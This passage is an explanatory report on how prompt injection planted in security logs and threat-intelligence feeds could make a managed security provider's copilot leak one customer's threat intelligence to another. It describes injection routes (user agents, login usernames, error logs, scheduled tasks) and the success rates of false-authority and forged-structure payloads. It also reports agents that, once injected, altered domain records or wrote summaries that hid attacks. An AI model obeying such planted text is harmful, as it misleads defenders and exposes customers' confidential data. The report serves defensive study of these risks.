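# Cross-tenant leakage of threat intelligence through prompt-injected security copilots

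## Security copilots, tenants and threat intelligence

A security copilot is a language-model assistant that summarises, queries and explains security data. Its users work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. They spend much of their day on alerts, logs and threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their tools, infrastructure and victims. A copilot lets them ask questions about this material in plain English.

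Many SOCs work for more than one organisation, so the copilot on an analyst's screen may have access to several customers' data. An attacker could plant text where the copilot will retrieve it, and that text could cause the copilot to put one customer's threat intelligence into another customer's session. The leak might go unnoticed until an audit. Nobody appears to have publicly reported this exact failure in a security copilot, so the scenario is hypothetical. But most of what it requires is ordinary in products on sale in 2026, and judging how likely it is takes some knowledge of how those products work.

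### From question to ticket

Microsoft Security Copilot is a convenient example because Microsoft publishes an outline of how it works. Microsoft's FAQ defines the product as an assistant for security and IT that draws on global threat intelligence, industry best practice and the customer's own data. In *Microsoft Security Copilot*, a consultant's guide to deploying the product, Bennett (2026) divides it into four layers: the user interface, an orchestration layer that prepares prompts and processes answers, the plugins that supply data, and the language model, which runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

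Suppose an alert shows a workstation has contacted a domain that nobody on the shift recognises. An analyst asks the copilot what the domain is, which other machines have contacted it, and whether anyone has linked it to a known threat group. She can ask in the copilot's own portal or in a side panel of another security product, such as Microsoft Defender.

Before her prompt reaches the model, it goes through a step that Microsoft calls grounding. Software calls plugins, which are connectors to particular stores of data, and then sends the model a modified prompt. For her question, a plugin can search the network connection records in a log store such as Microsoft Sentinel for every machine that has contacted the domain. Other plugins search threat intelligence, which in Microsoft's case includes articles and profiles from Defender Threat Intelligence, analytics reports from Defender XDR,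 and publications on software vulnerabilities. Outside products can also connect through plugins, including ServiceNow, which many companies use for their tickets. An analyst can switch plugins off, but the software selects which of the remaining ones to call.

The copilot retrieves data under the analyst's own account. In its privacy documentation, which still uses the product's earlier name, Microsoft states that the copilot "runs queries as the user" and so never has more privileges than the user. Bennett notes that an analyst needs the Sentinel Reader role to search Sentinel's logs, with or without the copilot. This rule keeps analysts from seeing data they have no right to, but it does much less when an analyst's account already has broad access.

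The model then receives the question, the retrieved log lines and the intelligence articles, along with standing instructions from the developer. All of this has to fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account when it produces an answer. Anything in the window can influence any part of the answer. A private record that played no part in the model's training can appear in its output only if something has first put that record into the window, so retrieval is the step to watch for leaks between customers. Microsoft's software can retrieve data more than once, because it processes the model's response iteratively and can call plugins again as it does so. What a later round retrieves can depend on what an earlier round brought in.

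The analyst reviews the answer. Microsoft treats her prompt, the retrieved information and the response as customer data. It keeps session data while the customer's subscription is active, unless the customer asks Microsoft to delete it.

If she finds the answer useful, she will probably copy some of it into a report for the customer or into a ticket, the record of an incident from first alert to closure. Microsoft has also moved this step closer to the copilot by making case management generally available inside Defender, as its *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced in November. Tickets tend to have more readers than copilot sessions. The next shift opens them, and the customer's own IT staff may too, as may anyone who has stolen a password from either group.

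Other vendors sell similar tools, and most of them now do more than answer questions. CrowdStrike (2026), whose assistant is called Charlotte AI, has a generally available feature in which several agents investigate at once across a customer's devices, accounts and cloud services. An agent pauses before using a sensitive tool so that an analyst can approve the action, reject it or inspect the agent's trace. Google Security Operations also has specialised agents that analyse alerts and investigate threats, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026). Microsoft now sells a second product, Perception, whose agents include one for threat intelligence.

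Microsoft describes Perception as "AI that acts" and writes in a separate post that Security Copilot "assists the human", but Security Copilot also has autonomous agents, so the two products differ less than these descriptions suggest. Nair (2026) reports in *Security Copilot Included In Microsoft 365 E5 And E7* that Security Copilot now comes with two of Microsoft's subscription plans for organisations, so a company can have a security copilot without separately deciding to buy one.

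### What analysts ask a language model

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the closest look so far at how SOC staff use such a tool. It analyses 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. eSentire detects and responds to attacks on behalf of other organisations around the clock. The model had no connection to the internet or to any SOC system, so it worked only with what the analysts typed or pasted. Use varied widely, with one analyst sending about 600 queries, more than the 34 least active analysts combined.

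The largest share of queries, 31%, were about commands, with users typically pasting one in and asking what it does. Another 22% were for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, correcting grammar or drafting an email. Code and scripts made up 11%. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Three quarters of the 532 conversations that Singh and colleagues identified were only two or three queries long.

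Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to help interpret information and make the decisions themselves. That is more reassuring about wrong verdicts than about leaks, because an analyst who asks the model to improve a paragraph usually means to send it to someone, and any detail that should not be in it gets sent too. Analysts also paste in commands from systems under investigation, so attackers presumably wrote some of the text that GPT-4 was explaining.

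The evidence is narrow and rather old. It covers one firm and one model from 2023, and the analysts were told not to share sensitive or identifying data with the model. The evidence doesn't show how they would behave with a copilot that fetches customer logs on its own.

### Tenants and the providers who look after them

A tenant is one customer's separate share of a service that many customers use. Bennett describes the separation between tenants in Security Copilot as logical, meaning that software keeps each customer's prompts, responses and files apart. Each customer's data sits in a workspace tied to a storage location that the customer chooses at the start and cannot change later. Bennett adds that Microsoft has run penetration tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system, against the boundaries around that data.

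Tenant boundaries block outsiders, but the staff of a managed security provider have to enter their customers' tenants to do their job. Such a provider runs security operations for several customers, often from one console.

Customers hire providers mainly because a SOC is expensive. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time workers can cover even without illness or holidays. A firm of 300 people will struggle to justify that expense for one post, let alone a team. A provider with thirty such customers can spread the cost among them, but only if its analysts do not have to log in to thirty separate systems. Providers therefore use a shared console, which puts alerts from every customer in one queue with the most urgent first.

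A second benefit is that a provider who has dealt with an intruder at one customer will recognise the same intruder sooner at the next. This makes the problem harder, because the benefit depends on knowledge moving from one tenant to another, in analysts' heads if not in their files. Customers pay for that experience, and a provider who let no knowledge cross would serve them less well.

The legal and technical basis for all this is delegated access, the rights that a customer grants to its provider's staff over the customer's data. Bennett lists cross-tenant access through Microsoft's two delegated-access mechanisms among the events that a customer can identify in the audit logs. Because the copilot runs queries as the user, it can potentially reach whatever the provider's analyst can, and that analyst may have rights in many tenants. Whether a single session can reach more than one tenant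 depends on the product and how the provider has set it up.

### Where threat intelligence comes from

Threat intelligence often circulates as indicators, which are concrete traces of an attack, such as a domain, an address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Longer reports combine indicators with an account of who is behind the attack and what they want. Some of this intelligence comes from a tenant's own logs. The rest is upstream threat intelligence, which reaches the copilot from a vendor, a sharing group or another customer.

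Vendors gather their threat intelligence from the products they have already sold. Microsoft executive Hayete Gallot said at a launch event in July that the company sees about 100 trillion signals a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026). By November the company's figure was more than 165 trillion, Business Standard reported, this time including partners' sources. Both figures are Microsoft's own and measure volume. Gallot warned that an agent working on the raw data would be slow and give terrible results, so Microsoft correlates and organises the signals before its agents use them. An analyst who reads a conclusion drawn from such data usually can't see which customers' machines produced the data.

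Specialist companies sell feeds of indicators and reports, usually under a licence that limits who the buyer may share them with. In sharing groups, which rely on trust, companies in the same industry tell each other about attacks they have seen and set conditions on who else may know. Banks, for example, have a long-established group called FS-ISAC.

The last source is other customers' incidents. When a provider responds to a break-in at one customer, it learns which domains and tools the intruder used and can look for them in its other customers' systems the same day. This intelligence is fresher than anything the provider could buy. It is also the most sensitive material a provider holds, since a single domain with a date beside it can reveal that a particular company was attacked and how far its investigation has got.

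Once all of this sits in one searchable store, the differences are hard to see. A domain name is the same string whether it came from a public article or a bank's confidential file, and a copilot can use information from both in one sentence.

### Prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user can then be an honest analyst, and the attacker may never have had an account on the copilot.

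The weakness comes from the way a language model takes in text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a number. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token,

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

and the software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved log lines are all in that one sequence. Nothing in the formula separates the tokens that are there to be obeyed from the tokens that are there to be examined.

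Developers try to separate instructions from data by marking where each part of the input begins and ends, and they train the model to give more weight to instructions from the developer and the user than to anything in a retrieved document. But the markers are also tokens, and the preference is a learned tendency, which is weaker than a rule that software enforces. By contrast, a program can send a database its command through one channel and the values to search for through another, and the database will then never run a value as a command, however it is worded. A language model receives instructions and data through a single channel, so a log entry phrased as an order has some chance of working as one. That chance varies with the model and the defences around it.

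Vendors know about this risk. The trade outlet RCPmag (2026), covering Microsoft's July announcements, pointed out that an agent that looks safe when it is created may meet malicious instructions once it starts working with users, files and connected systems. Microsoft Defender can now inspect the prompts and responses of agents that customers build with two Microsoft toolkits. According to Bennett, Microsoft secures the platform and the hosting of the model, while customers remain accountable for mitigating the risk of prompt injection in their own environment. It is not obvious who counts as the customer when a provider operates the copilot for thirty companies.

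### The bank and the supplier

In a hypothetical case, a managed security provider protects a bank (A) and a smaller company that supplies it (B). The same intruder has targeted both.

Bank A caught the intruder early. Its security team wrote a private report on his infrastructure, listing the domains he uses to control infected machines, the addresses of the servers he rents and the hashes of his tools. A has given the report to the provider so that the provider's analysts can look for him on A's network, and has agreed to no other use. The intruder does not know the report exists.

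The attacker has had more success at B, where he is already inside and using an employee's account. That account can open the tickets the provider writes for B, but he cannot see A's data or log in to the copilot.

The analyst with the unfamiliar domain works for this provider, and the workstation in her alert belongs to B. The domain is one of his. The most useful answer to her question is in A's report, which B is not allowed to see.

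A few lines of that report would help the intruder a good deal. If he learned which of his domains A had found, he could abandon those and keep the others, and he might work out from the details how A had detected him. A's alarms for the abandoned domains would then stop, and A could easily conclude that he had left.

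## What counts as a cross-tenant leak

A copilot could leak part of bank A's report to company B by copying a line into B's ticket, paraphrasing it, or confirming that another customer has encountered the same domain. A definition of a leak has to cover all three. It can't rely on matching text, because a language model can pass on a fact without repeating any string from the record.

### The definition

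Let x be a record, meaning any single item the copilot can retrieve, such as A's report, a log line or an indicator from a purchased feed. Let V(x) be the set of tenants that may see x. We count the provider as a tenant too, so for A's report V(x) contains A and the provider but not B. An answer shown to tenant t leaks x if t is not in V(x) and the answer depends on x.

"Depends" has a counterfactual meaning here: without x, the answer would have been different. Write the answer as f(D, q, r), where D is every record within the copilot's reach, q is the analyst's question together with the standing instructions, and r stands for the random choices the software makes as it picks tokens. The answer depends on x if

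f(D, q, r) ≠ f(D without x, q, r).

Only x differs between the two runs, so any text an attacker has planted is the same in both. If the copilot's answer to B links the unfamiliar domain to a known intruder, and the copilot would have found nothing without A's report, then it has leaked the report, however the answer is worded.

The definition does not require an attacker. *Confidentiality* concerns who may receive information, while *integrity* concerns whether untrustworthy information may influence an action. *SPA* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. When planted text steers a copilot into leaking data, the steering is a failure of integrity and the leak is a failure of confidentiality. An ordinary software bug could cause the same leak without planted text.

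### Noninterference

The idea behind the test is more than forty years old. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference. They modelled a computer system as a machine that takes commands from users, changes its state and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let out(u, w) be what user u sees after it. A group of users G does not interfere with another group H if, for every w and every user u in H,

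out(u, w) = out(u, w without G's commands).

With A's staff as G and B's staff as H, B must see exactly what it would have seen if A had never uploaded a report, raised an alert or asked the copilot anything. This is stricter than the definition of a leak, because it applies to a whole system and every possible history, whereas the definition of a leak applies to one answer.

Goguen and Meseguer's rules can let A inform the provider and the provider inform B while forbidding information from passing from A to B, because they did not assume that permission passes along a chain. A managed security provider works under this arrangement. They also meant their approach to cover manual systems, so it applies to an analyst who retypes a sentence from A's report into B's ticket. For permissions that change over time, they attached conditions to the rule. If A publishes its report next month, V(x)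 will grow, so whether there is a leak depends on who may see the report when B reads the answer.

SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits the idea with providing a formal basis for military security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a version of it for programs that call language models.

Working out what an output depends on can be hard, though. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, found the treatment of causes in such models "very tricky". Suppose a third customer, C, also holds a private report on the same domain. Removing either A's report or C's leaves the answer unchanged, because the copilot can draw on the other. A test that removes one record at a time therefore detects no leak, even though B has learned something that neither owner allowed it to know. The remedy is to compare the answers with and without the whole set of records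 that B may not see, which is closer to what Goguen and Meseguer did when they deleted everything a group had done.

The test can also be too sensitive. A's report might take up space in the context window and push out a public article, which changes the answer's wording without telling B anything useful but still strictly counts as dependence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about its labelled inputs, which would help to distinguish a change in punctuation from a disclosed domain. But a small amount of information can do a lot of damage, so these estimates are better for ranking leaks than for deciding which ones to ignore.

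### Who decides which tenants may see a record

A tenant decides who may see its own logs and reports. V(x), the set of parties allowed to see x, starts with that tenant alone and grows when the tenant grants delegated access or agrees to share x.

The licence for a purchased feed determines who may see it. If the licence lets the provider's analysts read the feed but doesn't let the provider pass it on, V(x) contains only the provider, and an indicator from the feed leaks when it appears in any customer's ticket. The customer's staff would have no reason to suspect a leak, because the indicator is accurate and useful to them.

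Most of the intelligence that people share with each other is labeled under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far a recipient may pass something on. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adopted version 2.0 in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels and a stricter variant of one of them, AMBER. The table applies each label to the report that A gave its provider.

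| Label | What a recipient may do | May the provider show the report to B? |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Share it with no one else | No, nor to another of its own analysts |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Share it within the recipient's own organisation, with people who need to know | No |
| TLP:AMBER | Share it within the organisation and with its clients, with people who need to know | Yes, if B needs it to protect itself |
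| TLP:GREEN | Share it with peers and partners in the same community, but not through public channels | Yes, if B belongs to that community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Share it with anyone, subject to copyright | Yes |

A could easily misunderstand what AMBER permits. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, and AMBER allows sharing with them by default so that they can protect themselves. B is a client of the provider and has the intruder inside its network, so it has a very strong claim to need the report. If A wrote only "TLP:AMBER" at the top, the provider could probably show B the relevant parts without breaking a rule. To prevent this, A would have to choose AMBER+STRICT or add its own restriction, which FIRST requires recipients to follow. A's refusal of any use outside its own network is such a restriction.

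RED limits information to named people or to those present at a meeting, but V(x) lists whole tenants, so for RED material it has to list individual people instead. A copilot that shows a RED report to the wrong person at A has broken the label without leaking anything across tenants.

FIRST designed the labels mainly for people to read, and leaves their use in automated exchanges to whoever builds the exchange. It did not design them to express licensing terms, but organisations may use them that way. In a 2015 mailing-list thread, *"Data Marking" syntaxes*, one operator wrote that it tagged proprietary vendor feeds AMBER by default. This is only one old example, but it shows the risk that a provider will share a feed with its clients because AMBER allows it, even if the vendor's licence does not.

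### How STIX carries the markings

Software often exchanges threat intelligence in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format published by the standards body OASIS. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines a permission as a separate object, called a marking definition. Each indicator, report or other item of intelligence can list the identifiers of the marking definitions that apply to it.

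A marking can cover a whole object or only part of it. In one OASIS example, an indicator's name is marked GREEN, its description AMBER, and its pattern, which a detection tool would match against, RED. OASIS's *Using Granular Markings* describes a similar case in which an organisation called Gotham National marks parts of an indicator separately but marks its whole record on the attacker, the Joker, RED.

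The format can therefore express fairly fine distinctions, but OASIS makes support for markings optional and sets no rule for what to do when several apply to the same object. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Data Markings*, the documentation for a commercial intelligence platform, says that the platform applies the most restrictive TLP colour but ignores markings on parts of an object when it imports data. Ignoring them can loosen the restriction on a RED pattern inside an otherwise GREEN object.

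AMBER+STRICT, one of A's two ways to keep its report from B, is also missing from the main standard, which still lists only the older labels white, green, amber and red. *Proposed STIX extension for TLP 2.0* (Piazza, 2022) proposed an extension for the new labels at CISA's request. A GitHub user, chadillac, later asked for the labels in a STIX software library in *CISA has new guidance on TLP markings and modifications*, and the reply pointed to an existing extension. But OASIS allows software to ignore extensions it doesn't support, so an old importer could drop the one marking that kept the report from B.

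A second extension, OASIS's *STIX 2.1 IEP 2.0 marking definition*, comes closer to covering licence terms. It encodes FIRST's Information Exchange Policy, which has fields for resale, for naming the provider of the information and for the actions a recipient may take. Without it, licence terms usually have to go into a free-text statement, which software generally can't interpret.

Even when a marking such as "AMBER" is preserved, it does not list tenants. The companies it covers depend on who the provider's customers are, and they change whenever the provider signs a new contract. Somebody has to translate the marking into V(x). The result is an ownership label, which is machine-readable data attached to a record that lists the tenants allowed to see it. The label helps only if it stays attached to the record while the copilot works.

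### Hard cases

Suppose one of the domains in A's report also appears in a published article. If the copilot would have given B the same answer from the article alone, the answer does not depend on the report and nothing has leaked. If the copilot adds that another customer saw the domain on 3 March, that detail can only have come from A, so the answer is a leak even though the domain is public. If the article exists but the copilot would not have found it, the answer depends on A's report and strictly counts as a leak, though B could have learned the same thing from a web search.

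**A yes-or-no answer can be a leak.** Suppose an analyst working for B asks whether any other customer has seen a file hash. If the only sighting is at A, a "yes" depends on A's records, so it is a leak unless A has agreed to such answers. Each answer is only one bit, but an intruder who read such answers in B's tickets for each of his twenty tools would learn which ones A had found.

The answer "no" also leaks information, because the intruder learns from it that his tool is still safe to use. The test on single answers misses this leak, since there is no record to remove if nobody has seen the hash. Noninterference rules it out because it compares all possible histories, including one in which A did see the hash and the answer would have been "yes". Goguen and Meseguer gave the example of a hidden file: if the file did not exist at the start, a user who isn't allowed to know about it must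 always be told that it doesn't exist, whatever anyone else has done since. A copilot that met this standard would give B the same reply whether or not another customer had seen the hash, for instance that it can't search other customers' data.

Some defences would miss this kind of leak because they only track data as it moves. *The LLMbda Calculus* makes this criticism of FIDES, a system that labels the information an agent has read. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover cases where a secret decides what a program does next, and in those cases an answer can reveal the secret without containing any of it. Refusals can leak too. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a design to stop AI agents leaking private data, a checker returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, so that no explanation reveals what a protected record contains. But if B's analyst can tell that the copilot blocked one hash and not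 another, she still gets her yes-or-no answer.

Customers may well want a provider to answer such questions. A policy can allow this by treating "at least one customer has seen this hash" as a separate record, with a wider V(x) that each contributing customer has agreed to. Goguen and Meseguer's framework supports this because it can express a rule that two groups may communicate only through a particular channel.

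**A summary without names.** The copilot tells B that "a bank supplied by your company" found the same intruder in March. B has only one customer that is a bank, so it can identify A. The answer is a leak because it depends on A's report, even though it doesn't name A. One setting in OASIS's version of the Information Exchange Policy addresses this problem by requiring recipients to contact the provider of information before acting on it. The policy gives the example of redacted information from which a recipient could still work out who was affected.

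Deciding what counts as a leak is harder if A has approved an anonymous summary for other customers. B is then allowed to see the summary, so an answer based on it does not leak A's report. But B could still identify A by combining the summary with a news story. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left this problem out of their approach, which did not try to stop people from inferring forbidden facts from permitted ones. The definition used here has the same gap, so someone has to check what a summary reveals before A approves it.

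A provider's analyst may be cleared to read both A's report and B's logs, and the copilot's best answer may draw on both. That answer leaks nothing while it stays in the provider's console. If she pastes it into B's ticket, everyone at B who can read the ticket can see it. The definition therefore has to apply to each place where the answer ends up. If R is the set of tenants whose people can read that place, the answer leaks x whenever it depends on x and R includes a tenant outside V(x). For the console, R is just the provider. For the ticket, it is the provider and B. Copying an answer from the console to the ticket can therefore cause a leak even if the copilot plays no part in the copying.

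**An invented indicator**, such as a domain or address made up by the language model, may match one in A's report by chance. The definition does not count this as a leak, because the answer would have been the same without the report. The chance of a match varies widely with the kind of indicator. There are about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, so if A's report lists 100 of them, a uniformly random guess has about one chance in 43 million of hitting one. For a 256-bit file hash, a coincidence is practically impossible. But if an intruder numbers his domains in sequence, a model that has seen two of them in B's own logs might well produce the third. A match is therefore strong evidence that the answer drew on a real record if the indicator is a hash, but only weak evidence if it is a predictable domain. The intruder can't tell a lucky guess from a real leak either, and may be just as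 alarmed by it.

### What a leak can cost

The harm from a leak depends mostly on who reads it. If only B's honest IT staff see a line of A's report, they may remove the intruder sooner and A may lose very little. The same line does far more harm if the intruder finds it in B's tickets.

An intruder in B's network can learn from A's report without seeing its text. If the provider's analyst blocks a domain at B because the report mentions it, the intruder may notice that his connection has failed and infer why. The Information Exchange Policy addresses this risk by letting a source restrict what recipients do as well as what they share. One setting allows only actions that are invisible outside the recipients' own networks. A looser one also allows indirect actions elsewhere, provided the attackers described in the intelligence would not see them. Since the intruder is already inside B's network,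 even an action confined to that network could warn him.

A leak can also name a victim. FIRST reserves TLP:RED for information that recipients can't act on without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved, and a report on a break-in at a bank fits that description. The bank might have to explain the break-in to its customers before it has finished investigating, because someone at a supplier read about it in a ticket.

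A leak may also expose the source of the intelligence. A member of a sharing group may pass on what it knows on condition that nobody says where it came from, and the Information Exchange Policy has a setting that forbids recipients to name the provider. Analysts generally want a copilot to cite its sources so that they can check its work, but in this case a correct citation would reveal the provider.

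A copilot's paraphrase might also breach the contract, just as a copy would, because the policy's resale setting can forbid a recipient to resell information either unmodified or in a "semantically equivalent format". A vendor could respond by ending the licence. A sharing group has fewer formal remedies, but its members can share less, which would harm every customer who benefited from the group's warnings, including those whose data never leaked.

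### Two neighbouring attacks

In a cross-tenant leak, data crosses the boundary between customers. The data can stay inside the provider's ordinary systems and reach a legitimate customer through a legitimate ticket. In the best-known attacks on AI assistants, injected instructions make the assistant send data to a server that the attacker controls. This breaches confidentiality, but it is not a cross-tenant leak if the attacker only steals tenant B's logs from B's own session. One attack can do both if tenant A's data enters B's session and is then sent to an outside server.

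Attackers also try to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. These instructions normally belong to the vendor or the provider, so revealing them discloses no tenant's record. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* treats system prompt extraction as a separate attack and, as a precaution, keeps data about its protected records out of the prompt. If a provider put its customers' names and current incidents in the system prompt, extracting it would be a cross-tenant leak, because anyone at B who did so could read about A.

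## How injected text reaches the copilot and how often it works

The intruder can get the copilot to put part of A's report into B's ticket only if text he wrote enters the model's context window and the model follows it. Getting text in is easy, because security logs are largely records of what attackers have sent. It is much less certain that the model will follow the text. In published tests, the success rate ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the injected text and the analyst's question.

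### Fields an outsider can write

A browser requesting a web page sends the server the page's address and a line called the user agent, which names the browser. Servers commonly log both, and the sender can fake either. Anyone who can reach the website can replace the browser's name with a sentence, without an account or password. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, also count the body of a web request, the name in a domain query and the username in a login attempt among the fields an attacker controls. They contrast injection through logs with injection through documents, where the attacker must plant text somewhere the victim will later look. With logs, the defender's own system collects the text, and one request can both attack the website and include an instruction to call the attack harmless.

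*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the managed security provider LevelBlue, demonstrates this on three services. A consultant on LevelBlue's SpiderLabs team put instructions into a user agent, a web address and the username of a failed login to an SSH server, which provides remote access. Each time, he asked a model to summarise the log, and the summary gave a false address for the machine behind the request. Windows recorded all 120 characters that he entered as the username in a failed login, and another 120 as the domain, although the documentation he found limited usernames to 20. A shorter instruction in those two fields made the summary blame a payroll workstation.

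In a follow-up, LevelBlue wrote that Microsoft's security response centre had not considered the field lengths serious enough for immediate servicing. For each scenario, LevelBlue shows a single answer from a model it doesn't name. The demonstrations show that the route exists, but they don't measure how often it works.

An attacker can also get his text logged by causing an error. An application that can't find a product, for instance, may log details of the request. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), studied AI agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. The researchers' tool maps the public parts of a system and sends malformed requests that are likely to cause errors, with the attacker's text wherever it fits. A burst of requests for pages that don't exist can then set off an alert that starts the agent's investigation. The attacker therefore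 has some influence over when the agent reads his text, and he needs no prior knowledge of the system.

Text from a blocked request can still reach an AI agent through the logs. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes an attack that researchers from Tenet, a security firm, presented at the DEF CON 34 conference. The attacker puts a fake scanner finding in the user agent of a request that Cloudflare's web firewall refuses, and Cloudflare logs the user agent along with the refusal. In Tenet's demonstration, a coding agent read the log and responded to the finding by changing the site's domain records, so that web and email traffic could go to the attacker.

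The intruder at company B can plant text in more places than an outsider, because he can also write to the machines he has compromised. For *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima hid instructions in the settings of a scheduled task on a Windows machine, which a forensic agent routinely reads when it lists scheduled tasks to look for malware. He also hid instructions in the headers of a web server's response, which the agent read when it looked up a suspicious connection. Malware authors have tried something similar outside the laboratory. Nakajima cites a sample, described by the security firm Check Point in 2025, that contained an instruction to forget earlier instructions and report that no malware was present.

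Injected text can also reach a copilot through upstream threat intelligence. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who submits an address to a crowd-sourced feed and writes an instruction in its description. The instruction has no effect until an ordinary event causes a SOC's software to look up that address. One such record could reach every tenant whose copilot uses the feed, whereas a log entry normally starts out in one tenant's data. The mechanism is plausible, but Gazani and colleagues planted all their test instructions in logs, so they have no success rate for the feed route.

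### From the log to the context window

A planted entry has no effect until software retrieves it for a model. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects log entries, parses them into named fields, stores them and raises an alert when an entry matches a rule. Any of these stages could shorten or drop a field. But a parser that recognises a user agent can put the whole string in the user-agent field, including the attacker's sentence. The entry then remains available for as long as the customer keeps its logs.

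For *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at DEF CON 34, Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each one reaches and steers the agents built on it. The abstract gives no figures, so the best numbers on retrieval come from a smaller artificial system.

In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a search step picks log excerpts relevant to the analyst's question and a model summarises them. The planted text, in a user agent, tried to get the attacker's email address into the summary as the contact for the incident. If r is the chance that the search retrieves the planted entry, and c is the chance that the model follows it once retrieved, then

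P(success) = r × c.

A success rate of zero can mean that the model did not follow the injected text or that the text was never retrieved, so the project measured retrieval separately. It tested five small open models under nine conditions, and the injection succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%). The table gives the average success rate across the models.

| Log entries in the batch | One planted entry | One planted entry worded like a security event | Several planted entries |
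|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% (never retrieved) | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% | 1.2% |

The other two zero results are more informative, because the search retrieved the planted entry every time and the models still didn't follow it. Surrounding log entries seem to make models less likely to follow an injected instruction. Repeating the instruction made the attack less successful in the smallest batch, perhaps because the models began to treat the repeated text as noise.

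An analyst's questions tend to retrieve small batches of log entries. The analyst in the example wants to know which of B's machines have contacted an unfamiliar domain. B's logs may contain only a handful of matching entries, and the intruder can write part of each one because he controls the domain and the software connecting to it. A precise search will therefore reliably retrieve his text with little else around it. He can't count on every question favoring him this way, but he doesn't need every one to.

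An attacker can also spread an instruction over several log entries, so that a filter checking them one at a time finds only harmless fragments. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this context stitching and reports that it succeeded 76.4% of the time. The attack presumably works only if the search retrieves all the important fragments together, which is more likely when one question covers all of the attacker's activity.

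### How often the model obeys

Pandey and Bhujang ran the most systematic of the log experiments. For each condition, they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them recording attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through a website. They appended injected text to one attacker-controlled field in each of those 120 entries. They then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

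The tests used four kinds of injected text. The first was a direct command to ignore earlier instructions. The second was a false claim of authority, such as a statement that an administrator had already approved the entry. The third imitated the structure of the prompt, with a copy of the marker that ends the log followed by a fake verdict. The fourth was an instruction made to look like encoded data.

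The experiment combined four kinds of text, three tasks and four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions. At the first level, which had no defence, the software pasted the log fields straight into the prompt. The second level wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases, and the fourth kept the tags but restricted the output to a fixed set of labels or sentences.

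Direct commands never got an attack labelled benign, and text imitating encoded data failed on every task. The other two techniques succeeded much more often (see table). On the summary task, successes include summaries that omit the attack or play it down.

| Task and injected text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
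| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error at about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences between columns may be due to chance. The average success rate across all kinds of text and tasks fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with fixed output, the strongest defence.

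These averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because they include the texts that hardly ever worked. An attacker who had read the study would use the most successful text for each task. The average success rate over the three tasks would then be about 68% without defences and 30% against fixed output.

The result for summaries is the most relevant to a leak. With forged structure and no defence, none of the summaries explicitly labelled the entry benign, but 96% omitted the attack, softened it or concluded that nothing needed doing. Injected text can influence what a model includes when it writes prose, and a leak also depends on the model including A's information in an answer for B.

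Karanjai and colleagues ran a larger test, using three production models and 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, take over the output or extract information. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2% without defences. The published abstract gives no separate rate for extracting information, which would be the most useful number here. If the four aims had similar weight, the high average makes it unlikely that extraction failed altogether.

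A third approach is to change as little as possible. For *The Weight of Evidence*, a DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson, a Microsoft employee, altered one piece of the evidence shown to a triage agent in each trial. She found that one attacker-controlled field can change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stays coherent, but she doesn't report how often in her abstract.

### How the analyst words the question

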